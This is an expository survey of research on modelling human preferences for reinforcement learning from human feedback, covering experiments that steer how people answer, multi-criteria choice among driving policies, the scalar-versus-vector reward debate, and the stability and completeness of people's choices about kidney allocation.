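Engineers can try to change how people answer instead of adapting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes learning a reward from people's comparisons. The three methods were meant to change how people used their rewards to compare segments, without changing the rewards themselves.

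One group saw each segment's partial return on the screen, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. Researchers can show these numbers only when they already know the reward, so the method shows what is possible but has no practical use.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments that start from the same square in the same order as regret. The participants practised on sample pairs with feedback, then compared 50 new pairs. For each new pair, the researchers asked them directly, on screen, which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned. A follow-up taught people in the delivery game but tested them in a space game with different rewards.

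The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly, assuming people always choose the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

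| What changed | People per group | Model | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | About 40 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | About 40 | Segment regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | 10 | Segment regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
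| Training, then a new game | 10 | Segment regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording | 9 | Segment regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People were easier to move towards partial return than towards regret, partly because they started further away from it. In the control groups of the training and wording experiments, segment regret predicted 69 to 73 per cent of the answers and partial return only 54 to 60 per cent, which agrees with the original experiment. People also found regret more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained in regret averaged 6.3 and those trained in partial return 4.2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because it was too tiring to calculate regret and learn a second game. The people in that group did report more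 difficulty concentrating.

Another experiment on question wording added tunnels that took the van to a random place. Asking about decision-making lowered the share of answers predicted by regret from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" raised the share that fitted expected results from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The significance tests treat every answer as independent evidence, but each training group had only ten people, who each gave about 50 answers. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing the checks. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

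Better agreement with a model did not always produce better driving. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but a computer that assumed partial return still learned to drive poorly from their answers in the delivery game. Most of the pairs were random, and too few showed a van finishing early for the computer to determine the constant. The driving improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which a van finished early.

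### A poor fit with the right reward

Everyone in the delivery game learned the same amounts of money for coins, roadblocks and sheep. Yet partial return predicted about half of the answers in one group and three quarters in another, only because the second group saw an extra number on the screen. An engineer who saw only the first group's answers might have wrongly concluded that no reward function could represent these people, because the engineer and the participants had read the question differently.

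Segment regret is calculated from V* and Q*, which are sums of a scalar reward, so unlike regret theory it is not an alternative to such a reward. When segment regret fits people's preferences better than partial return does, this shows only that people consider what happens after the clip ends.

The researchers gave everyone the same reward, a sum over steps with a fixed amount for each feature. The game therefore tests how people turn a known reward into answers. A good fit is not evidence that people's own preferences are additive, have fixed weights or are the same from person to person.

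Training people to follow a model makes it harder to find out whether the model fits their preferences. In the game, the researchers could correct a practice answer because they knew the reward. When someone compares ways for a robot to care for their mother, nobody else knows the right answer, and training them to apply a formula could remove the answers that would have shown that the formula doesn't fit.

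A better test would use a prediction on which partial return, segment regret and bootstrapped return all agree. Suppose the van reaches the same crossing by a brick road in one pair of clips and by an ordinary road in another, and both pairs then show the same two continuations. The shared opening within each pair cancels out under all three models, so people should prefer the same continuation in both pairs. If someone reliably prefers one continuation after the brick road and the other after the ordinary road, a different reading of the question can't explain it, and the reward would have to depend on how the van reached the crossing.

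## Driving styles judged on several criteria

In the delivery game, the researchers decided what every coin and roadblock was worth. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) instead let people judge self-driving cars by their own standards. Participants were asked which of two cars they would rather ride in and which was better on each of five criteria. Their answers show how well a weighted sum of the criteria predicts the overall choice. The answers are also relevant to a dispute among reinforcement learning researchers about whether a scalar reward is enough.

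### Five cars and six questions

The researchers programmed five policies for a simulated car. Each policy maximised its own weighted sum of nine features, such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Policy A drove slowly in the right-hand lane, and B drove as fast as possible in the left-hand lane. C drove cautiously and avoided collisions, D tended to steer towards other cars and obstacles, and E kept to the centre lane and overtook when it could.

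Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched animations of the cars on an empty road, among traffic cones and among other cars. For each of the ten pairs of policies, they said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which one they would choose to take them to their destination. The table shows the percentage who chose the first policy in each pair.

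| Pair | Overall | Less aggressive | More predictable | Quicker | More conservative | Lower collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 39 | 64 | 57 | 16 | 59 | 52 |
| A over C | 25 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 41 |
| A over D | 43 | 41 | 50 | 32 | 57 | 50 |
| A over E | 34 | 39 | 41 | 30 | 39 | 43 |
| B over C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 89 | 32 | 32 |
| B over D | 50 | 30 | 39 | 82 | 34 | 55 |
| B over E | 50 | 25 | 45 | 68 | 32 | 55 |
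| C over D | 57 | 55 | 43 | 73 | 48 | 55 |
| C over E | 61 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 57 |
| D over E | 48 | 52 | 57 | 41 | 50 | 50 |

These percentages fit 44 answers per pair rather than 50, so some answers are probably missing. Most people preferred C overall to each of the other policies. C also did well on most of the separate criteria, but 89 per cent thought B was quicker.

The participants also rated how much each criterion mattered to them. The average weights were nearly equal: 0.22 for collision risk, 0.21 for aggressiveness, 0.20 for quickness, 0.19 for predictability and 0.18 for conservativeness.

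### A mixture that no option beats

A *von Neumann winner* is a mixture of options that no option beats on average. To use a mixture, a computer draws one option at random, with the probabilities that the mixture specifies. Let P(i,j) be the share of people who prefer option i to option j, with P(i,i) = ½, and let π_i be the probability of drawing option i. The mixture's average share against option j is

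P(π,j) = π₁P(1,j) + … + πₙP(n,j)

The von Neumann winner is the mixture whose smallest share against any option is as large as possible. Von Neumann's theorem about two-player games guarantees that this smallest share is ½. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can find the mixture.

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer X to Y, 60 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 60 per cent prefer Z to X. Every option loses to another, which can happen when researchers pool answers from people with different rankings. A mixture of 20 per cent X, 20 per cent Y and 60 per cent Z gets exactly half of the votes against each option. Against X, for example, it gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5. In the driving data, C beats every other policy, so there is no such cycle at the top and the von Neumann winner is C alone.

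The formula assumes that a mixture's share is the average of its parts' shares. Bhatia and colleagues give an invented example of two cars, one designed for comfort and one for speed, where 60 per cent of people prefer the comfortable car. By the formula, a car that mixes the two policies equally gets 45 per cent against the comfortable car and 55 per cent against the fast one, so it cannot beat both. But people might well prefer it to both if the comfortable car is far too slow and the fast car far too rough.

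### A target for every criterion

Bhatia and colleagues propose the *Blackwell winner* as an extension to several criteria, inspired by the mathematician David Blackwell's work on games with several payoffs at once. The designer first chooses a *target set* S, which contains every acceptable combination of shares on the criteria. The computer then looks for the mixture that stays closest to this set against its most difficult rival:

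Blackwell winner = the mixture π for which the largest distance from P(π,j) to S, over all rivals j, is smallest

P(π,j) is now a list of shares, one for each criterion, and the computer calculates each share with the same averaging formula. In the study, the distance from this list to the target set is the smallest number t such that adding at most t to each share brings the list into the set.

Suppose 90 per cent of people find the first car more comfortable, 90 per cent find the second car faster, and the target is at least 40 per cent on each criterion. Either car alone gets 10 per cent on its weaker criterion against the other, which is 30 points too low. Choosing each car half the time gets 30 per cent on comfort against the first car and 30 per cent on speed against the second. This mixture is never more than 10 points short, which makes it the Blackwell winner.

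No fixed weights would single out this mixture. The comfortable car wins if comfort has the larger weight, the fast car wins if speed does, and every mixture ties if the weights are equal. A target set, however, can represent fixed weights if the designer includes every combination whose weighted average is at least 50 per cent.

When the target set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, the largest distance is a convex function of the mixture. A computer can then improve the mixture in small steps without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

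Bhatia and colleagues chose two target sets before collecting any data. One required at least 25 per cent on every criterion, and shares for low aggressiveness and low collision risk that add up to at least 90 per cent. C alone misses this target because only 11 per cent of people found it quicker than B. E gets 32 per cent on quickness against B, but its shares for low aggressiveness and low collision risk against C add up to only 86 per cent. R2, the mixture computed for this target, is 65 per cent E, 31 per cent C and 4 per cent other policies. The averaging formula gives R2 just over 25 per cent on quickness against B, and two safety shares against C that add up to just over 90 per cent.

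The other target set required at least 40 per cent on collision risk, 20 per cent on quickness and 30 per cent on the remaining criteria. It led to R1, a more even mixture of 31 per cent E, 30 per cent C, 15 per cent B, 15 per cent D and 9 per cent A.

### How the mixtures did

In a second phase, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the five original policies. Twenty-seven of them (66 per cent) preferred R2 to C, while 66 per cent preferred it to A, 73 per cent to B, 56 per cent to D and 51 per cent to E. R1 did much worse, with only 29 per cent preferring it to C and 39 per cent to E. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the target set, and Bhatia and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set could cause unexpected behaviour.

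If people were evenly split between C and R2, a majority this large for R2 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. But the researchers had two mixtures that could have beaten C. Allowing for both roughly doubles the figure to 6 per cent, so the evidence for R2 is only suggestive.

Bhatia and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed weights, including equal weights, the participants' own weights and weights fitted to their overall choices. All nine selected C. The researchers attribute this failure to people combining the criteria non-linearly. But the nine calculations also used the averaging formula to predict how R2 would do, and people's answers directly contradict that formula.

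| Criterion | R2's share against C, by the averaging formula | R2's actual share against C |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 45% | 59% |
| Overall | 42% | 66% |

The formula is almost right for quickness, but it underestimates R2 by 14 to 27 points on the other four criteria. These figures are evidence against Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, which requires the formula to hold on each criterion and fail only for the overall choice.

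Fixed weights work much better with the shares that R2 actually received. Applying the average weights from the first phase to them gives

0.21 × 66 + 0.19 × 61 + 0.20 × 44 + 0.18 × 71 + 0.22 × 59 ≈ 60 per cent

which is fairly close to the actual 66 per cent. The same calculation identifies the more popular car in all ten comparisons of the second phase, though only barely for R2 against E. This is modest evidence for fixed weights. People answered all six questions about a pair together, and someone who liked a car may have rated it higher on everything. The percentages also describe the group, so individuals could have had very different weights or none.

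R2 probably did better than the policies it mixed because combining them produced a new driving style. The car drew a policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, or five times in an 80-step ride, so about 88 per cent of such rides combined at least two policies. A scalar reward can assign a higher value to a ride that combines caution with some overtaking than to a ride with only one of them. R2's success is therefore a problem for the averaging formula, but not for scalar rewards.

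### The case against a scalar

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger must recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. They distinguish this claim about abilities from the reward hypothesis, which is about goals. But they also state that a scalar reward can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

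Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute this. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Most decisions outside simple games involve several objectives that conflict.
2. Fixed weights can't lead to every compromise that someone might consider best.
3. No scalar can represent certain preferences, such as a strict priority for safety over speed.
4. Goals change, and a system that has learned from a scalar reward can't adapt to this quickly.

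They conclude that a system should receive a *vector reward*, with a separate number for each objective. Research on systems that learn from such rewards is called *multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

The first two premises are true but don't rule out a scalar reward. No fixed weights fitted the person who preferred (4,4) to both (10,0) and (0,10), but using the lower of the two scores as the reward did. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. This rules out a fixed weight on food, but a scalar reward can depend on how hungry the animal is.

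The third premise describes a real exception. If safety has ten levels and speed has a score from 0 to 99, then 100 × safety + speed ranks every ride correctly for someone who always puts safety first. If both can take any value on a continuous scale, no single number can rank every ride correctly for that person. This matters in practice because the probability of a crash can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a crash has a value of −K and the largest possible gain in speed has a value of 1. A system that maximises the expected total will accept any additional crash risk below 1/K in exchange for that gain. Someone who always puts safety first would refuse, however small the risk, so no finite K is large enough. Such a strict priority violates the continuity axiom, but it is probably rare among passengers, since most people accept some extra risk to save time.

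### Any fixed rule gives a number

Defenders of scalar rewards can reply that every fixed rule for combining scores produces one number, which a system could receive as its reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall that Richard Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They accept that a designer can turn a non-linear rule into a scalar reward by calculating it at the end of each task. The system then needs to know its accumulated scores, because the best next step depends on them.

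Suppose the value of a ride is the lower of its total scores for speed and comfort. If the first half scores (5,0), meaning 5 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second half that scores (0,5) raises the value from 0 to 5, while another (5,0) adds nothing. If the first half scores (0,5), a second half that scores (5,0) raises the value to 5, while another (0,5) adds nothing. The second half therefore has no fixed reward of its own. Adding the running totals for speed and comfort to the description of the situation solves this problem.

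Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that a system will learn slowly if it receives its whole reward at the end. A designer can avoid this by rewarding each change in value as it happens. When the total scores go from (3,5) to (4,5), the lower score rises by 1, so the reward is 1. When they go from (4,5) to (4,6), the lower score doesn't change, so the reward is 0. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value of the ride. But the system has to track both scores to calculate the rewards, so it still has to measure the criteria separately even though the reward is a scalar.

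### When people change the weights

A fixed rule for combining scores isn't enough if people change their minds. Suppose one policy has total scores of (8,2) for speed and comfort and another has (3,6). With equal weights, the policies are worth 5 and 4.5, so the system chooses the first. If the passenger later gives comfort a weight of 0.8, they are worth 3.2 and 5.4, and the second policy is better. A system that stored the separate scores can switch immediately, but one that stored only 5 and 4.5 has to learn the new values from experience.

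*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that learn a set of policies, one for each way the user might weigh the objectives. The user chooses a policy, reviews the results and can choose again without retraining the system. Vamplew and colleagues want this cycle for self-driving cars, which have to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. They argue that the engineers who build a car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and that other people should decide these trade-offs.

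Separate scores also help people find out what went wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If it has a single score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451. With separate scores, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it the wrong weight.

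These are good reasons to keep the scores separate, but they concern how a system learns and how people supervise it. They don't show that a passenger's preferences at a given time can't be represented by one number. Some changes in preference also fit a single lasting reward, as with the supervisor whose ranking depended on the day of the week. Unforeseen changes are difficult because the designer could not have included their causes in the reward.

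### On average or in every ride

A more fundamental objection is that one can apply the same rule either to each ride or to the average of many rides. Suppose a fast but rough policy scores (10,0) for speed and comfort, a slow but smooth policy scores (0,10), and a computer tosses a coin before each ride to choose between them. The average scores are (5,5). If value is the lower of the two scores, there are two ways to calculate it:

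value of the average scores = min(5,5) = 5

average value of the rides = ½ × min(10,0) + ½ × min(0,10) = 0

Hayes and colleagues call the first calculation *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. The two always agree when the weights are fixed, but they can lead to opposite choices under the lower-score rule. For example, a policy that scores (4,4) on every ride is worth 4 by either calculation, which is less than the coin toss is worth when the rule is applied to average scores but more than it is worth when the rule is applied to each ride.

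The appropriate calculation depends on the person's situation. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with flexible working hours can make up for a late arrival on another day, but a commuter who is fined for being late needs every journey to be on time. A patient may be treated only once, and would probably object if a computer chose the medicine at random. Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. If a hundred passengers each take one ride with the coin-toss policy, the operator sees average scores close to (5,5), although every passenger had a ride worth 0.

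Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that a system whose reward already combines the scores can maximise only the average value of the rides. This restriction follows from the axioms. By the first calculation, the fast and smooth policies are each worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 5. Under expected utility, a lottery cannot be better than all of its possible outcomes, so this preference violates independence, as did the animal's limit on average risk. Someone who cares about average scores can still rank every policy by a single number, the lower of the two averages, but no additive reward for their rides can represent that ranking.

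A defender of scalar rewards could treat a series of rides as one outcome and apply the rule to the series' average scores. The expected value of the coin-toss policy would then depend on the number of rides.

| Number of rides | Expected value of the coin-toss policy | Value of the steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4 |

This version satisfies expected utility again, and a scalar reward can represent it if the system carries the totals over from one ride to the next. But it makes different predictions from a rule that uses only the expected scores. Alternating between fast and smooth rides gives exactly (5,5) after every two rides. Someone who cares about the totals they experience should prefer this to tossing a coin, which may produce many rough rides by bad luck, while someone who cares only about the expected scores should be indifferent.

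### A question that would separate them

To find out which calculation fits a person, a researcher could first ask them to compare the three kinds of ride without any coin toss. The person has to prefer the steady ride to both the fast and the smooth one, which rules out fixed weights on these scores. The researcher should describe the rides in minutes and in amounts of braking and swerving, so that the person doesn't have to interpret the scores. The main question is then:

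*For your commute over the next year, would you choose a steady ride every day, or a coin toss each morning between a fast, rough ride and a slow, smooth one?*

People who want balance in every ride should choose the steady one. People who choose the coin toss care about balance over the year. The researcher should then ask them the same question about a single ride that they will never repeat. If they now choose the steady ride, they care about their totals over the year, and a scalar reward that depends on earlier rides can represent this. If they still choose the coin toss, and do so again when the researcher repeats the questions, they prefer a lottery to the steady ride even though they like each of the lottery's outcomes less than the steady ride, and no expected utility function over these rides can represent that preference.

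The driving study can't separate these groups, because R2 mixed its policies within each ride. Someone who wants balance in every ride could like R2, but so could someone who cares only about averages. A version of R2 that picks one policy at random before each ride and uses it throughout would remove the ambiguity. A passenger who values each ride separately and prefers C to the other four policies should also prefer C to that version.

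## Deciding which patient gets a kidney

People find it harder to say which of two patients should get the only available kidney than which of two cars they would rather ride in, and some would rather not answer. Researchers who want computers to help with such decisions ask members of the public to choose between invented patients, then fit a score to the answers. If people change their answers or wish they could avoid the question, the score may represent preferences that they don't have.

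### The same patients in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose the same patient on different days. They asked participants to compare 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least 300 questions.

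The table shows one pair the researchers expected to be easy and the three they expected to be hard. The last column gives the average share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice for that pair.

| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Matched own usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 years, 2 elderly dependents, 5 years waiting, could work 30 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 5 years, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
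| Gains 25 years, 2 dependents, 5 years waiting, 10 hours, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 dependent, 7 years waiting, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Gains 10 years, 1 dependent, 5 years waiting, 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Gains 5 years, no dependents, 7 years waiting, 20 hours, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 dependents, 3 years waiting, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

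On the hard pairs, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would depart from their more frequent answer about 41 per cent of the time, so these people were far from guessing. The near-even split on the third pair therefore comes mainly from disagreement between people. A single score fitted to everyone's answers would be almost equal for those two patients, even though most individuals usually favoured one of them.

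Haste doesn't explain the changes. On the hard pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to it. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in the easy pair above also differ in all five features.

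Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights to each person's answers. The best predictor of how consistently people answered repeated pairs was the gap between the two patients' fitted scores, with larger gaps linked to more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.43 on the hard pairs). This is partly circular, because the repeated pairs were among the answers used to fit the weights, and giving different answers to the same pair pulls the two patients' scores together.

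This wavering matters for anyone who fits a model to a single session, because people change their answers on the hard pairs, which reveal more about their exact trade-offs than easy pairs do. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average. When a computer that always followed one fixed rule answered instead, the models still agreed on only 89 per cent. More than half of the disagreement between sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to just 60 answers.

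The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But noise around fixed weights would also produce a gap, because the computer made no mistakes. The researchers were surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 73 per cent of pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because those models were trained on all of each person's sessions, which reduces the fitting error.

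### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to reason aloud about the same kind of choice. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules. Each compared three pairs of patients, including two pairs that people had found hard in the stability study.

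Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they thought dialysis became seriously dangerous. Some made the importance of one feature depend on another. Two said that dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Fixed weights on the raw features can't represent these rules, but a single number still can if an engineer changes the features, for example by scoring "any dependents" as 1 and "none" as 0, or by adding a feature for young patients with children.

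Other rules compare two patients and can't be turned into a score for each one. Seven participants ignored differences they considered small. One made years of life the top priority and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Tversky's employer used the same kind of rule for IQ and experience, and it can lead to the same kind of cycle here. With only three pairs per person, the interviewers couldn't check whether anyone's choices formed a cycle.

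While explaining their views, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Many participants picked "assign weights and add them up" as the best description of how they decided, but they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much.

A reanalysis of the stability data gives some reason for caution about assuming that people's explanations describe what drives their choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model that learns a separate curve for each feature, which can represent thresholds, and lets one feature change the effect of others. The model predicted 90 per cent of individuals' choices in both studies, while an ordinary weighted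 sum predicted 90 per cent in one and 89 per cent in the other.

Predictive accuracy does not distinguish well between the models, however. Cousins and colleagues also simulated people who followed the kinds of rules interviewees had described. The weighted sum still predicted 85 per cent of their choices, compared with 89 per cent for the more flexible model. In the flexible model of one real participant, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. That model's accuracy was 78 per cent, against 76 per cent for the weighted sum, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models give every patient a score, so neither could represent a rule that leads to a cycle.

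### Equally good or impossible to compare

A forced choice can't show why someone wavers between two patients. They may be indifferent, they may have a slight preference but make errors in applying it, or they may have *incomplete preferences*, meaning they neither prefer one patient nor consider the two equally good choices. Repeated answers can split about evenly in all three cases, but only incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom.

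Philosophers distinguish indifference from incompleteness with the *small-improvement test*. When a person prefers neither A nor B, the test compares B with A⁺, a slightly better version of A that the person prefers to A. If A and B were equally good, then by transitivity the person would also have to prefer A⁺ to B. So if the person still has no preference between A⁺ and B, then A and B were not equally good.

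Suppose patient A would gain 10 years and has one dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. Someone who counts a dependent as worth exactly 10 years is indifferent between them, and would choose A if A's gain rose to 11 years. Another person thinks a dependent is worth between 5 and 15 years but can't be more precise. To this person, A is worth between 15 and 25 years, and B is worth 20. Raising A's gain to 11 years improves A at every exchange rate, but A is then worth between 16 and 26 years, so it still isn't clearly better than B. A is better at every rate only if A's gain exceeds 15 years.

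This second person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. The set resembles the set of possible weights in minimax regret. More questions would shrink that earlier set, because it represented what the computer hadn't yet learned, but there may be nothing more to learn about this person's preferences.

Noise makes the test difficult to apply to forced choices.

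| Explanation | A or B | A⁺ or A | A⁺ or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, no errors | Either | A⁺ | A⁺ |
| Equal scores in the Bradley–Terry model | Even split | A⁺ slightly more often | A⁺ slightly more often |
| Incomplete preferences | No preference | A⁺ | No preference |

If an extra year adds 0.2 to the score, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose A⁺ over B 55 per cent of the time. A lead that small would need about 400 answers to reach twice its standard error. But the model's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so it must also predict 55 per cent for A⁺ over A, which is implausible because the two patients are identical except that A⁺ lives a year longer. If someone almost always picks A⁺ over A and still splits evenly between A⁺ and B, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. A complete ranking might still fit, since people may make more errors when patients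 differ in more ways. To test whether it does, researchers have to let people decline to choose.

### Tossing a coin or paying to wait

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Sixty participants had to choose a patient, and the other 62 could also choose to flip a coin. For each question, the "majority patient" is the one who received more votes.

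| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

If the people who tossed a coin had no preference, forcing them to choose would split their 275 answers evenly, and the majority patient would get 77 per cent of the second group's votes. In the first group, which had to choose, that patient got 83 per cent. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the first group's answers that would have been coin tosses went to the majority patient. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes toss the coin even when they don't find the patients equivalent.

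People may also choose a coin toss when they can compare the patients. In one example, the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to pick a patient, but that most preferred a coin toss when it was an option. They could probably compare the patients, since nothing counts in favour of the heavier drinker. They may think that one drink is too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney, and use it only when they have no other way to choose. If so, one drink fewer can't serve as the small improvement in the test, which requires an improvement that the person actually prefers.

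A second survey asked each participant 40 questions to compare several explanations for coin tosses, and 106 people used the coin at least once. The researchers gave the coin its own score and varied what that score depended on. A model in which people toss a coin when the patients are close in value was the best fit for 29 people, and one in which they do so when both patients are attractive was the best fit for 22. A model based on conflict, in which people toss a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, was not the best fit for anyone. Conflict between features is the most obvious source of incomplete preferences, so this result is some evidence against incomplete preferences. But the researchers tried only one formula for conflict and fitted it to just 20 answers per person, and a neural network was the best fit for 30 people, more than any of these models.

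Tossing a coin is free, and people may do it just to avoid responsibility, so economists have charged people for postponing a choice. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 that two options count as incomparable if someone pays a small amount to postpone choosing between them. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option will do. In the experiment described in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people faced 75 choices between lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". The computer then drew one of the 75 at random to pay out. Anyone who had postponed that choice then had to make it, and lost half a euro or half a pound. Paying rules out simple indifference, but a person with a complete ranking might also pay for more time to work it out.

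*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) uses a different charge. People can select several items from a menu, and at the end they return to one menu drawn at random. If they selected every item on it, they get one at random. If they selected only some and now want an item they left out, they lose part of their money. Selecting everything risks nothing for someone who is truly indifferent, but someone who is only undecided gives up the chance to decide later. The kidney surveys had no such incentives, and no real patient depended on the answers.

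### One criterion that always comes first

Some people may find the choice easy because one criterion always comes first. These *lexicographic preferences* work like alphabetical order. The most important criterion decides, and the next one matters only if there is an exact tie.

When every criterion has a limited number of levels, a weighted sum can represent such a priority, as 100 × safety + speed did for car rides.

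This doesn't work if the first criterion is continuous. Suppose the years gained, x, can be any number between 0 and 30 and always come first, and having dependents (1) or not (0) only breaks ties. A utility function u would have to satisfy

u(x,0) < u(x,1) for every x

u(x,1) < u(x′,0) whenever x < x′

Each x then has its own interval between u(x,0) and u(x,1), and the intervals don't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each x would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 30 than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

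Doctors never measure years so precisely, and the more practical problem is risk, as it was with car crashes. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Let z be that outcome, and let p and q be safe lotteries with p ≻ q. Continuity requires some probability α at which αp + (1−α)z is as good as q. But the mixture is worse than q whenever α is below 1, because it carries some risk of z, and better than q when α is 1, because it is then just p. No α makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

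The other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can still hold. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a list of utilities whose expected values are compared in lexicographic order, with each one used only to break ties in those before it. With a single bad outcome of this kind, two utilities are enough. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of staying safe and an expected reward of 5 beats one with a 98 per cent chance and an expected reward of 500. The animal's cap on average risk differs because it also violated independence.

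Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. They assume that past events don't alter how a person compares two futures, unless an event makes all futures equally good. For an event e followed by a future τ, the utility is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers. With two priorities, this means

first utility = r₁ + a × (first utility of the future)

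second utility = r₂ + b × (first utility of the future) + c × (second utility of the future)

where a and c are positive unless e ends everything that matters. The first priority can affect the second number, but the second can never affect the first. If it could, enough of the second priority would eventually make up for a loss in the first.

The interviews show little sign of such strict priorities. The participant who put years of life first did so only when the difference in years was large enough. Another valued time on the waiting list, but would choose someone with one year to live over someone who had waited ten years. To test for a lexicographic preference, a researcher would have to make the difference in the first criterion tiny and the other differences as large as possible, then see whether the person still decides by the first criterion.

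### Values that people refuse to trade

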